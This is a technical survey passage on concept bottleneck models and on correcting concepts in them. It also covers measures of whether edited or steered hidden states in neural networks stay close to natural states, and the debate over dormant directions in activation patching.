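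This rule only approximates conditioning, because the shift is 2.58 standard deviations whether the user corrects a bad mistake or confirms a value the network already predicted with near certainty. Under exact conditioning, confirming a value the network had predicted with full certainty would not change any other concept.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested their model on synthetic data, on the bird photographs, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object. For CIFAR-10, they used 143 concepts that other AI models had generated and labelled. Before any correction, their model identified 69.9% of birds, compared with 67.7% for a bottleneck model that treats concepts separately. Once users corrected concepts, its accuracy on both concepts and labels rose faster than its rivals', especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model matched or beat it on labels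 only when users had corrected most of the concepts. The advantage remained when the corrections came in random order, so it doesn't just reflect a better choice of which concepts to correct.

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds the updating step to an already trained model. After each correction, a small extra network uses the current concept values to update every concept the user hasn't set. Training simulates sequences of corrections and penalises the difference between the network's output and the true concepts. The average penalty is lowest when the network outputs each concept's probability given the current values, so concept realignment amounts to learning to condition on those values.

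On the bird data, where users corrected related attributes in groups, realignment reduced the concept error to a tenth of its original value after 11 corrections instead of 23. On Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 85 concepts and 50 kinds of animal, the same reduction took about 16 corrections instead of more than 60. Label accuracy improved less, with 98% on AwA2 reached after 12 corrections instead of 19. Realignment helped less on a set of celebrity photographs with eight concepts, which Singhi and colleagues attribute to the concepts being few and noisy. It also helped less when users corrected concepts in a different order from the one used in training.

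These benchmarks favour propagation because every photograph of a species in the bird data has the same concept labels, and AwA2 gives each kind of animal a fixed profile. Once a few corrections have narrowed down the species, most of the other labels follow, even for parts of the bird that the photograph doesn't show. Patients with the same diagnosis vary much more in their findings, so propagation will probably save fewer corrections on X-rays than on birds.

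### Later versions and unnamed information

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance predictor to an already trained concept bottleneck model. Each training step corrects a random set of concepts and then calculates the loss, training the predictor on the kind of corrections it will handle in use.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the update to information outside the named concepts. When a concept list omits something the label depends on, designers often add extra "residual" variables, but correcting a concept usually leaves these unchanged. Marcou and colleagues put concepts and residuals in one Gaussian distribution, so that correcting a concept shifts both. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, their model identified 68.2% of birds before any correction, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic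 model without residuals. With 9 of the 85 AwA2 concepts, the figures were 91.8% and 68.4%.

Even with the shared covariance, correcting concepts barely changed label accuracy when there were 500 residual variables, unless training also penalised wrong labels after a full set of corrections. Marcou and colleagues also warn that concepts and residuals may vary together across images without being correlated for any one image, in which case a correction has little effect on the residuals. They call this a limitation, but if the image fully determines the residual information, a correction shouldn't change it.

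Their results on AwA2 include a possible case of collateral change. The average quality of the concept predictions fell slightly after the first corrections and then recovered, and the original stochastic model showed a similar dip on the full concept list. Most likely, the first corrections made the predictions for some uncorrected concepts worse. The percentile rule, which Marcou and colleagues used, could be responsible, because it can shift other concepts in the wrong direction when a correction confirms a confident prediction. The network already predicted AwA2 concepts almost perfectly, so a randomly chosen correction would usually do this.

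### Causal graphs over concepts

Other designs propagate corrections along the arrows in a graph of concepts. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes these graph-based models from standard bottleneck models, where arrows run only from concepts to the label. A graph-based model predicts each concept from the image and from that concept's parents in the graph. If wings is a parent of flight, correcting wings affects the prediction for flight, but not the reverse. The Causal Concept Graph Models of Dominici and colleagues (2025) work this way.

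*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses a structural causal model, in which each concept is a function of its parents and a background term for everything the graph leaves out. The network infers the background terms from the image, then calculates each concept as a weighted sum of its parents, with weights that depend on that concept's background term. This suits a what-if question about one photographed animal, because the background terms preserve what is particular to that animal while the edit changes downstream concepts. De Felice and colleagues report more accurate readings for downstream concepts with fewer corrections.

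Chen and Zhao show why it is hard to apply the do-operator to a particular image. Let A be the full list of concept values and X the image. If the concepts are the image's only direct causes, then

$$P^{do}(A\mid X)\;\propto\;\frac{P^{do}(A)}{P(A)}\,P(A\mid X)$$

The formula takes its fraction from the graph and its last term from the network. In the wings example, setting flight to 1 gives the correct value of 0.2 for wings. The formula can fail if something outside the list also affects the image, and an exact answer would then require a model of how images change under interventions. Chen and Zhao's approximation multiplies the network's concept probabilities by those from the graph, with a weight to balance the two.

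On five datasets, their model was slightly ahead of five others in most cases on ordinary images, and well ahead on images unlike the training data. These results support propagation, but they don't favour the do-operator over conditioning, because the experts in the tests corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards. When every cause is set before its effects, deleting the arrows into the corrected concepts makes no difference, so the do-operator and conditioning give the same result on any given graph.

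### When a learned correlation is spurious

De Felice and colleagues object that stochastic bottleneck models and Causal Concept Graph Models capture only associations, which makes them vulnerable to spurious correlations. In their example, a model attributes lung cancer to both "smoker" and "cough", which could suggest that less coughing would lower the risk of cancer. This is a serious fault if the model has to answer what-if questions, but no fault if it processes corrections, because a cough is evidence of lung cancer.

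A correlation may also arise by chance in a small dataset. To reduce this risk, Vandenhirtz and colleagues penalise the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹, each of which is zero when the two corresponding logits are independent given all the others. The strength of the penalty made little difference in their tests, although the version with image-specific covariances overfitted slightly without it.

The penalty can't remove a correlation that is real in the training data but absent where people use the model. Suppose a network learned from intensive-care patients, most of whom had edema and effusion together, and a clinic uses it for patients who usually have only one. Correcting the edema concept would add effusions that aren't there. A causal graph can also fail when the population changes. If someone uses the wings model on a collection of penguins and ostriches, it will still raise flight to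 0.9. The arrow from wings to flight is correct, but its strength depended on a mix of species that has changed.

Causal models also depend on a correct graph, as *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) stresses. Chen and Zhao assume that the graph is known and that no hidden factor influences two of its concepts. De Felice and colleagues derive their graph from data. When the direction of an arrow is uncertain, they give a language model relevant documents and use the most common of its ten answers. Fenoglio and colleagues consider that any one hospital's graph may be unreliable, so they pool graphs from several hospitals and keep the arrows with the most support. Pooling reduces independent errors but doesn't correct a mistake that all the hospitals share.

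A simpler response is to let people inspect the dependencies. Vandenhirtz and colleagues display the learned correlations as a matrix and suggest that users could edit its entries. A radiologist could then weaken a link between edema and effusion if she doesn't believe it holds for her patients.

Strict isolation avoids spurious updates, but only by treating every correlation as zero. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) propose a minimum requirement that shows why this is a problem. After a correction, a model should do at least as well as an ideal classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. If the task is to predict whether the animal can fly, an ideal classifier that knows only whether it has wings gives the true answer an average probability of 0.82. For winged animals that the network has misread, a flight reading left at 0.26 gives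 the true answer an average probability of only 0.31.

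## Measurements of how far edited states lie from natural ones

Researchers can check whether an edited state is off-distribution by measuring its distance from natural states. The result depends on whether they measure the distance to the original state, the average natural state, the nearest natural states or natural states as a set.

### Distance to the original state and to the average

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance ‖z′ − z‖ between the edited state z′ and the original state z. As the earlier example of two correlated coordinates showed, it can favour an edit that breaks a correlation over one that preserves it. It also has to be judged against the typical distance between two natural states. A change of 10 is small if that distance is 90 and large if it is 12. Laguna and colleagues also tried cosine distance in their editing method. It compares only the directions of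 two states, so multiplying a state by ten counts as no change.

A more informative measurement is the distance from an edited state to the natural state the edit should have produced, if there is one. Grant and colleagues measure this by matching each edited state with a natural counterpart.

Mahalanobis distance from the average natural state detects broken correlations, but it misses gaps in the data, such as the empty centre of a ring.

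### Distance to the nearest natural states

A nearest-neighbour measure detects when an edited state z′ lies in the empty centre of a ring of natural states. It is the smallest distance ‖z′ − xᵢ‖ from z′ to a stored reference set of natural states x₁, …, xₙ. For a ring of radius r, this distance is r at the centre and small on the ring.

Distance from natural states becomes less sensitive to an edit as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a state has 4,096 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two natural states then typically lie about 90.5 apart. An edit that moves one of them by 10 standard deviations in a single direction raises that distance by only 0.6%, to about 91.1. If the states vary in only 100 dimensions, the same edit raises the typical distance by 22%, from 14.1 to 17.3, which is much easier to detect.

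Grant and colleagues describe two refinements that compare an edited state with the local shape of the data instead of with single points. For local PCA distance, they take the nearest neighbours of a reference state xᵢ and find the few directions that account for at least 95% of their variance. These directions define a flat patch, and the distance is the length of the part of z′ − xᵢ perpendicular to it, minimised over all reference states. Local linear reconstruction error is the difference between z′ and its closest approximation as a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights that add up to 1.

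Both measures can miss an edited state that lies far from its neighbours but in the same plane. For example, if two neighbours lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the edited state lies at 100, weights of −99 and 100 rebuild it exactly, so the error is zero. Grant and colleagues call the weighted sum a convex combination, which would rule out negative weights, but their constraint allows them. Measuring the distance to the nearest neighbour, which is 99 here, would reveal the problem.

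### Comparing whole sets with Earth Mover's Distance

Suppose an edit turns 1,000 different hidden states into copies of one natural state. Every copy has a nearest-neighbour distance of zero, although the edit has destroyed almost all the variation between inputs. Earth Mover's Distance detects this because it compares two sets of states instead of scoring each state separately. For sets of equal size N, it pairs every edited state with a different natural state and chooses the pairing with the smallest average distance:

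$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-\hat x_{\pi(i)}\rVert$$

The x's are natural states, the x̂'s are edited states, and π is a pairing between them. The earth mover's distance is named for the work of moving a heap of earth into a new shape.

The distance is calculated using whichever pairing of states makes it smallest, so it doesn't reflect which state belongs to which input. If a hospital's software shuffled hidden states among patients, the distance would be zero because the set of states would be the same, even though the patients now had one another's findings.

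An average can also hide a rare failure. If an edit moves one state in 1,000 by 50 and leaves the others unchanged, it adds at most 0.05 to the average distance. Squaring the distances makes such a failure more visible. Grant and colleagues give the formula with plain distances, but they computed an approximation called the Sinkhorn loss with the software setting p = 2, which uses half the squared distance. With that setting, pairing the displaced state with its original would add 1.25.

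### Principal-component plots

Researchers most often present these comparisons as plots. They usually plot the states along the first two principal components, which are the two directions in which the states vary most. It is easy to see when edited states form a separate cloud, but clouds that overlap in the plot may still differ in directions it leaves out.

Suppose natural states have standard deviations of 4 and 3 along the two leading directions and 0.1 along a third. An edit moves a state by 2 along the third direction, which is 20 natural standard deviations. If half the plotted states are edited, the shift adds only 1 to the variance in that direction, far below the leading variances of 16 and 9, so a plot of the two leading directions doesn't show it. This is a serious weakness of such plots when the edits are along a probe's weight vector, because those edits tend to push states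 in directions where natural states vary little.

Laguna and colleagues used such a plot to examine how λ, the weight on matching the desired concept values, affects the edited states. They used a small network with 256 numbers per layer and synthetic data in which the concepts fully determine the label. At λ = 0.2, the edited states mostly stayed near the natural ones on the first two components. At λ = 0.4, the edited states shifted visibly, and many fell outside the natural cloud. Laguna and colleagues suggest tuning λ if the edited states need to be plausible.

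This plot shows only two of 256 components. It doesn't measure the distance between edited and natural states, or estimate how much two batches of natural states would differ. The overlap at 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that those edited states were natural. The separation at 0.4 is stronger evidence that those states were unnatural, because states that are far apart in two directions are at least as far apart in the full space.

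The main experiments used λ = 0.8, which Laguna and colleagues chose as an average case without tuning. By the earlier simplified one-concept calculation, an edit at this setting is about one and a half times as long as one at λ = 0.4, where many states had already left the cloud. The plot doesn't show where an X-ray classifier's states would lie at λ = 0.8, but it gives a reason to check. On the same synthetic data, corrections improved the label more at higher values of λ, so at least in this case the visible shift didn't cancel the benefit of the edit.

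### Learned densities and denoisers

A density model estimates how common states are in each region. Kernel density estimation, which Grant and colleagues include among their measures, places a small Gaussian bump on every reference state and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat p(z') \propto \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z'-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. The score is −log p̂(z′), so a higher score means a less typical state. In two or three dimensions, the density estimate can follow clusters and curved shapes. When thousands of numbers vary independently, the largest term in the sum is usually much larger than the rest, so the score depends almost entirely on the squared distance to the nearest reference state and adds little to the nearest-neighbour measure.

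A neural network can learn a more flexible description. One option is a denoiser, which learns to recover natural states from copies to which researchers have added random noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best possible denoiser D satisfies

$$D(x)-x=\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x)$$

where p_σ is the density of the noisy states. The right-hand side points towards regions where states are more common, so a large correction suggests that x lies off the natural distribution. The diffusion model in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* extends this principle to many levels of noise.

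The size of the correction can be misleading, though. Halfway between two identical clusters, the pulls towards each cluster cancel and the correction is zero, however empty the space between them. A density score avoids this mistake but can be high for unnatural states. The density of a Gaussian distribution is highest at its average, but in 4,096 dimensions practically no natural state lies near the average. An edit that shrank every state towards the average would therefore raise the states' density scores while making them less typical. Checking for scores above the normal range as well as below it can detect this.

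### Three interventions compared with natural baselines

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of intervention in language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average hidden states of two conditions, here to make the model treat one entity in a prompt as if it were in another's position. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state from a small number of learned features. Researchers often edit those features before rebuilding the state, but Grant and colleagues measured the rebuilding alone. Boundless Distributed Alignment Search (Boundless DAS) learns a rotation of the hidden state in which some coordinates carry a variable from a hypothesised algorithm, then replaces those coordinates with the ones from another input's state.

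| Intervention | Model and layer | States compared | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all layers (layer 10 for the plot) | 100 contexts at 4 token positions, per layer | The entity or attribute that naturally occurs in the intended position |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 | The state before reconstruction |
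| Boundless DAS | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, at the layer used in the original study | 1,000 | A state from an input with the expected values of the variables |

The researchers computed the Earth Mover's Distance from a sample of natural states to the edited states, using all dimensions. For a baseline, they measured the distance from the same sample to the edited states' natural counterparts. This is a good control because two samples of natural states never match exactly, and the counterparts keep the mix of inputs comparable. The edited states were further from the natural sample than the baseline was, and the principal-component plots also showed a difference.

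These methods often achieve high behavioural accuracy, so an edited state can produce the intended answer without being natural. Grant and colleagues add that the divergence doesn't by itself invalidate the methods or the conclusions people have drawn with them. The autoencoder result is the simplest to interpret because reconstruction isn't supposed to change any concept, so every difference between the rebuilt state and the original is an error.

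Grant and colleagues present the distances as plots without numerical values. The comparison can't rank the three methods because the layers, tasks and sample sizes differ. Their appendix plots further measures, including nearest-neighbour distances, exclusive pairings, local PCA distance, reconstruction error and kernel density. These test whether the difference depends on one definition of distance, but several use the same Euclidean distances, so they aren't independent confirmations.

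### Choices that change the result

A good edit can look unnatural when it is compared with the wrong reference data. Suppose 20% of patients in a hospital have edema, and an editor switches the edema concept on for everyone. Even if every edited state is natural for a patient with edema, the edited states as a group will differ from the hospital's unedited states, because only a fifth of those come from patients with edema. The fair comparison is with natural states that have the intended concept values, but these can be scarce. For Boundless DAS, the original dataset contained few exact matches, so Grant and colleagues generated an input with the right values for each intervention. The model produces the resulting states without any edit, but the generated inputs may differ from its training data.

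Layer and token position also matter. For mean-difference patching, Grant and colleagues plotted layer 10 because it had the smallest Earth Mover's distance, but they note that this measure didn't always match how divergent the plots looked. Either could be misleading, since the distance covers every dimension and the plots show only two. Their reported distance for this method is an average over all layers, so if state vectors are longer in some layers, those layers will influence the average more. Dividing each distance by the same layer's baseline would reduce this problem. A reference set that mixes every token position in a text covers a wide range of states, so an edited state could fall within that range and still be very unusual for the word it belongs to. Steering is harder still to assess because it usually changes many positions at once, and Mishra and colleagues proved that a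 match with a natural state at one position almost surely doesn't carry over to the next.

Measured distances depend on sample size, even between natural states. Suppose the average and covariance of 1,000-dimensional Gaussian states are estimated from 2,000 examples. Those examples have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,000, but new natural states average about 2,000, because the estimates fit chance patterns in the examples. Without held-out natural states for comparison, a researcher would attribute the doubling to the edit. Earth Mover's Distance has the same problem, and collecting more data does little to remove it. If states vary in d dimensions, halving the distance between two natural samples takes roughly 2^d times as many states, or about 10³⁰ times as many when d is 100. The distance from edited to natural states therefore needs to be compared with the distance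 between two natural samples of the same size.

Researchers may also want to know whether an edit is more unusual than an arbitrary change of the same length. A random vector drawn uniformly from all directions is a poor control, because it ignores the correlations among natural states and makes most edits look natural by comparison. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT 2*, a post on perturbing that language model's activations, credits earlier work by Heimersheim with using random states that match the mean and covariance of real ones. That work moved each original state towards a random one, which also subtracts part of the original. The post calls this an unfair comparison for directions that don't subtract it, and proposes controls that mix random or real states without including the original.

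A doctor who edits a model's hidden state for one patient needs a score for that state, while a researcher evaluating an editing method can compare thousands of states, so the two can reach different conclusions. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, an increase of 21 in squared Mahalanobis distance was too small to detect in a single state. With 1,000 edited states and 1,000 separate natural ones, the difference between the average squared distances has a standard error of about 4, so the same increase is clear. This doesn't show that any particular edited state lies outside the natural range.

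Averages can also hide whether an edit affects most states slightly or a few severely. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, but cautions that a high variance can have several causes. A histogram gives more detail. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* used one to compare how much a model's output changes under sparse-autoencoder reconstruction and under random substitution. The whole distribution had shifted, so the higher average wasn't due to a few outliers.

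### Whether distance predicts how well an edit works

A distance is more useful if it predicts something other than itself. Grant and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. They trained 30 alignments, which are the transformations that DAS uses to find the coordinates to copy. These covered two splits of the data, five random seeds and three training objectives. They then regressed intervention accuracy, the share of edits that led to the predicted answer, on Earth Mover's Distance:

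$$\text{accuracy}=0.989-0.342\times\text{EMD}$$

Accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.2 points). Distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

That interval probably understates the uncertainty. The 30 alignments share data splits and seeds, and the regression's errors are strongly skewed because a few alignments are much less accurate than the line predicts. The training objectives could also have affected distance and accuracy separately. The distance covered only the dimensions that each alignment identified as causal, which excludes most of the noise. In a real language model, finding those dimensions is usually the purpose of the experiment, and a distance over all dimensions would mix harmless departures with harmful ones.

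## Experiments on whether unnatural states cause harm

Grant and colleagues' regression linked greater distance from natural states to less accurate edits, but it couldn't show that the distance caused the errors. Researchers who follow an edited state through the later layers sometimes find that those layers process it exactly as they would a natural state.

### Departures that change nothing

The harmless changes described earlier, which the next layer's weight matrix turns into zero, make up that matrix's null space. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything the network computes after the edit. Write ψ for that computation and X for a set of hidden states. A change v is harmless to the output over X if

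$$\psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

This definition also covers directions that later layers use only coarsely. Suppose one coordinate of an X-ray classifier's state records the severity of edema and another records effusion, and the later layers check only whether the effusion coordinate is positive. The two rise together, so natural states include (1, 1) and (5, 5) but nothing near (5, 1). Copying the effusion value from the mild case into the severe one produces the unnatural state (5, 1), but the output stays the same because the effusion coordinate is still positive.

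An edited state can leave the region that natural states occupy without crossing any decision boundary, in which case the output doesn't change. But the layers between the edit and the output may still have behaved unusually, so a claim about one of those layers could be wrong.

### A pathway that natural inputs never use

To show how an edit can mislead, Grant and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand. Its hidden state has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

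- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network adds up the three units and chooses class A if the total is above zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The edit uses the usual vector, the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to a B state is supposed to turn it into an A state.

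| State | Hidden state | Units 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited states get the label A, so a researcher who checked only the label would count both edits as successes. But the edited B1 gets its total entirely from unit 3, which is zero for all four natural states. The edit worked by switching on a hidden pathway, so its success is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

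The edited B2 is also unlike any natural state, but it produces exactly the same values in the next layer's three units as the natural A1, so all later computation is identical for the two. Both edited states lie 0.87 from the nearest natural state, yet only the other edit uses a pathway that natural inputs never use.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited B1 to the nearest point on the line between A1 and A2, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 switches off and the total falls to zero. They take this as confirmation that the edit worked only because it left the natural region. But the check doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden pathway. Moving the edited B2 to the line leads to the same point and also removes its A label, though unit 3 was never on, because this network doesn't classify the average of class A as an A.

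### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An edit can also give the right label in every test and the wrong one elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant change: it is harmless in some contexts but not in all of them. They demonstrate it by extending the same network with a context value c, which stands for other information reaching the later layers. The network now chooses the highest of three scores, with ties going to A:

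- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + c − 1

For the edited B1, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5, so the label is A when c is at most 0.75 and C when c is higher. Grant and colleagues note that natural states never give C when c is below 1, but with these weights, the lowest value at which any natural state switches to C is 1.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited state therefore produces a label that no natural state would, and a researcher who tested only lower values of c would miss this. The edited B2 switches at 1.25, just as A1 does.

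Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts, reporting any departure outside the null space, and checking for units that become active only after an edit. In this network, such a check would flag the edited B1 but not the edited B2.

Grant and colleagues chose the weights to produce these failures, so the networks show that the failures are possible but not how often they occur in trained networks. Counting the failures there would require a reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, which Grant and colleagues acknowledge they don't have.

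### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already reported a related problem in trained language models. They studied patches along a single direction v of length 1, which copy the reading v·h′ from one input's hidden state h′ into another's:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Such a patch changes the output only if the two inputs' activations differ along v and moving along v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from unrelated directions. The activations may differ along a direction that lies in the null space and is therefore disconnected from the output. Another direction may be able to affect the output but be dormant, meaning that activations hardly vary along it across natural inputs. If v is the sum of these two directions, the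 activations differ along v because of the disconnected part, and the patch then changes the output by moving the activation along the dormant part.

Their smallest example turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose x is 1, and a researcher replaces the state's component along the direction midway between these two units with the component from an input of 5. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. Copying the third unit, which normally carries the input, would have given the same output, but this edit left that unit unchanged.

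Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, in this case "Mary". Earlier work had found that one of the model's MLP layers contributed little to this task. An MLP layer in this model expands the hidden state to 3,072 numbers, then compresses the result to 768. The model adds this output to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

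The researchers trained one direction in the MLP layer and one in the residual stream to carry the information about which name came first. They then tested both on new names, objects and sentence templates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the patched model preferred the wrong name.

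| Patch | Reduction in log-odds | Share of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction nearly halved the log-odds, but most of that effect disappeared when its null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself, was removed. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its null-space part. Copying the entire MLP layer from the other input slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, so the learned MLP direction's effect doesn't come from the way the layer naturally differs between the two inputs.

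Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. This is their best evidence that such a direction doesn't have to reflect anything the layer has learned.

They obtained similar results with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Some directions could make the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome", and the effect again depended on the null-space part. They argue that this explains why ROME, a method for rewriting facts in a model's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A dormant route may be acceptable to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but the edit's success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

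Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Natural hidden states vary in many directions, and nothing keeps them from varying in those that the next layer ignores (its null space). A direction that correctly describes how a network represents something will therefore often have a null-space part. Researchers who distrust every direction that depends on such a part may reject good explanations along with bad ones.

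Wu and colleagues illustrate this with Makelov and colleagues' small network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the obvious correct answer. Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Putting this shorter vector into the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

This calculation depends on using a vector shorter than 1, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length removes the loss and gives an output of exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one direction perpendicular to its null space. The small network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

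More generally, the rescaled test keeps the full effect of any direction along which the two natural states differ, however much of that direction lies in the null space. So the test is fairer to directions that follow natural variation than Wu and colleagues suggest.

They also criticize Makelov and colleagues' experiments. GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the name problems, so they interpret a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own replication gave about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They also warn that the log-odds measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing the answer. For the experiment on facts, they object that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so training may have produced a direction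 that only returns the other answer.

The objection about facts is strong, because a direction that works for one pair is little evidence of how the model stores facts in general. The example with near-equal probabilities is less relevant to the name task, where the average log-odds of 3.5 favour the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% lowers that to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the answer rarely flips. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with this effect would together flip the answer.

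The two groups still disagree about how to describe the MLP layer. It may play no part in the task, or it may make two contributions that cancel on natural inputs, as in x − x + x, until a patch separates them. The model's normal output is the same either way. Makelov and colleagues admit that a true explanation is hard to define, but they think it unlikely that strong contributions would so often cancel almost exactly. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases of such cancellation as evidence of hidden causal structure.

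Whichever description is right, such a patch moves the hidden state away from natural ones, because natural states by definition don't vary along a dormant direction. Grant and colleagues, who share a co-author with the reply, make this point.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to exist in most MLP layers between two communicating parts of a network. This doesn't imply that ordinary concept edits often use them. Their training procedure searched for directions that changed the output, so it was likely to find a dormant route if one existed. Training a probe only to read a concept doesn't favor such directions, although the hand-built network shows that an edit can activate a hidden pathway by accident.

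### Damage at increasing strengths

If leaving the natural region causes damage, the damage should grow as an edit pushes a state further out. *Why Steering Works* turns its assumption that states become harder to decode away from the natural surface into a formula for their validity, or ease of decoding. For a positive steering strength m, the average validity is

$$D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

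Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered state is closest to the surface, L₊ sets how quickly validity declines, and p₊ sets the shape of the decline. Negative strengths have their own three constants. For example, with m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4 and p₊ = 1, validity is 0.5 at a strength of 2 and 0.2 at a strength of 4.

The paper compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Preference is the log-odds of the answer that shows the target concept over the one that doesn't. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers at all. The formulas for the fitted curves are

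$$\text{preference}=(a\,m+c)\,D(m)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=c'\,D(m)+b'$$

so steering can increase preference directly, but it affects utility only through lost validity. The preference and utility curves have separate versions of D.

The experiments covered two models (Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct), three datasets and seven ways of producing the edit. Some of these methods changed weights instead of adding a vector. The curves accounted for 96 to 99% of the variation in utility and 83 to 99% of the variation in preference. Utility was usually highest when the edit strength was near zero and declined in both directions.

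These close fits show that damage increases smoothly with strength, but they are weak evidence that distance from natural states is the cause. The fits use steering strength, and the paper infers distance from it instead of measuring it. The constant m₊, which is supposed to mark where the steered path meets the surface, is also fitted. The utility curve has eight adjustable constants, enough to match many smooth curves that peak and then level off. As with Raj's results, damage may increase simply because stronger edits change more behaviour.

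The utility measure also falls when the model switches to a third answer, even a good one. Experiments that steer along a fitted surface test the role of distance more directly.

In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) found little damage when they steered Ace-Step, a text-to-music model, within a limited range of strengths. They steered it towards or away from nine concepts, such as piano, female vocals and a faster tempo, and capped each method's strength at the point where it changed the audio about as much as switching to a different text prompt would. Within that range, the average automatic quality score was between 6.76 and 6.80 for every method except one that altered the prompt's text embedding, which scored 6.69. In a listening study with 32 people, the methods differed less in their ratings for audio quality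 than in their ratings for introducing the concept without spoiling the music.

This is useful evidence that moderate steering needn't spoil the output. But Staniszewski and colleagues measured distance between audio clips, not hidden states, so the edited states may have been highly unnatural. The calibration also makes a good result more likely, because a method that badly distorts the audio reaches the limit at a low strength. The quality scores are averages over the whole range of strengths, so they could hide a decline at the strongest settings.

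In the same study, when the researchers steered only the two of Ace-Step's 24 cross-attention layers that mainly control musical concepts, the simplest steering method achieved about 40% more of the intended change for a given amount of change in the audio. Edits to different layers can therefore change the audio by the same amount but differ in how much of that change is intended.

### Tolerance of random perturbations

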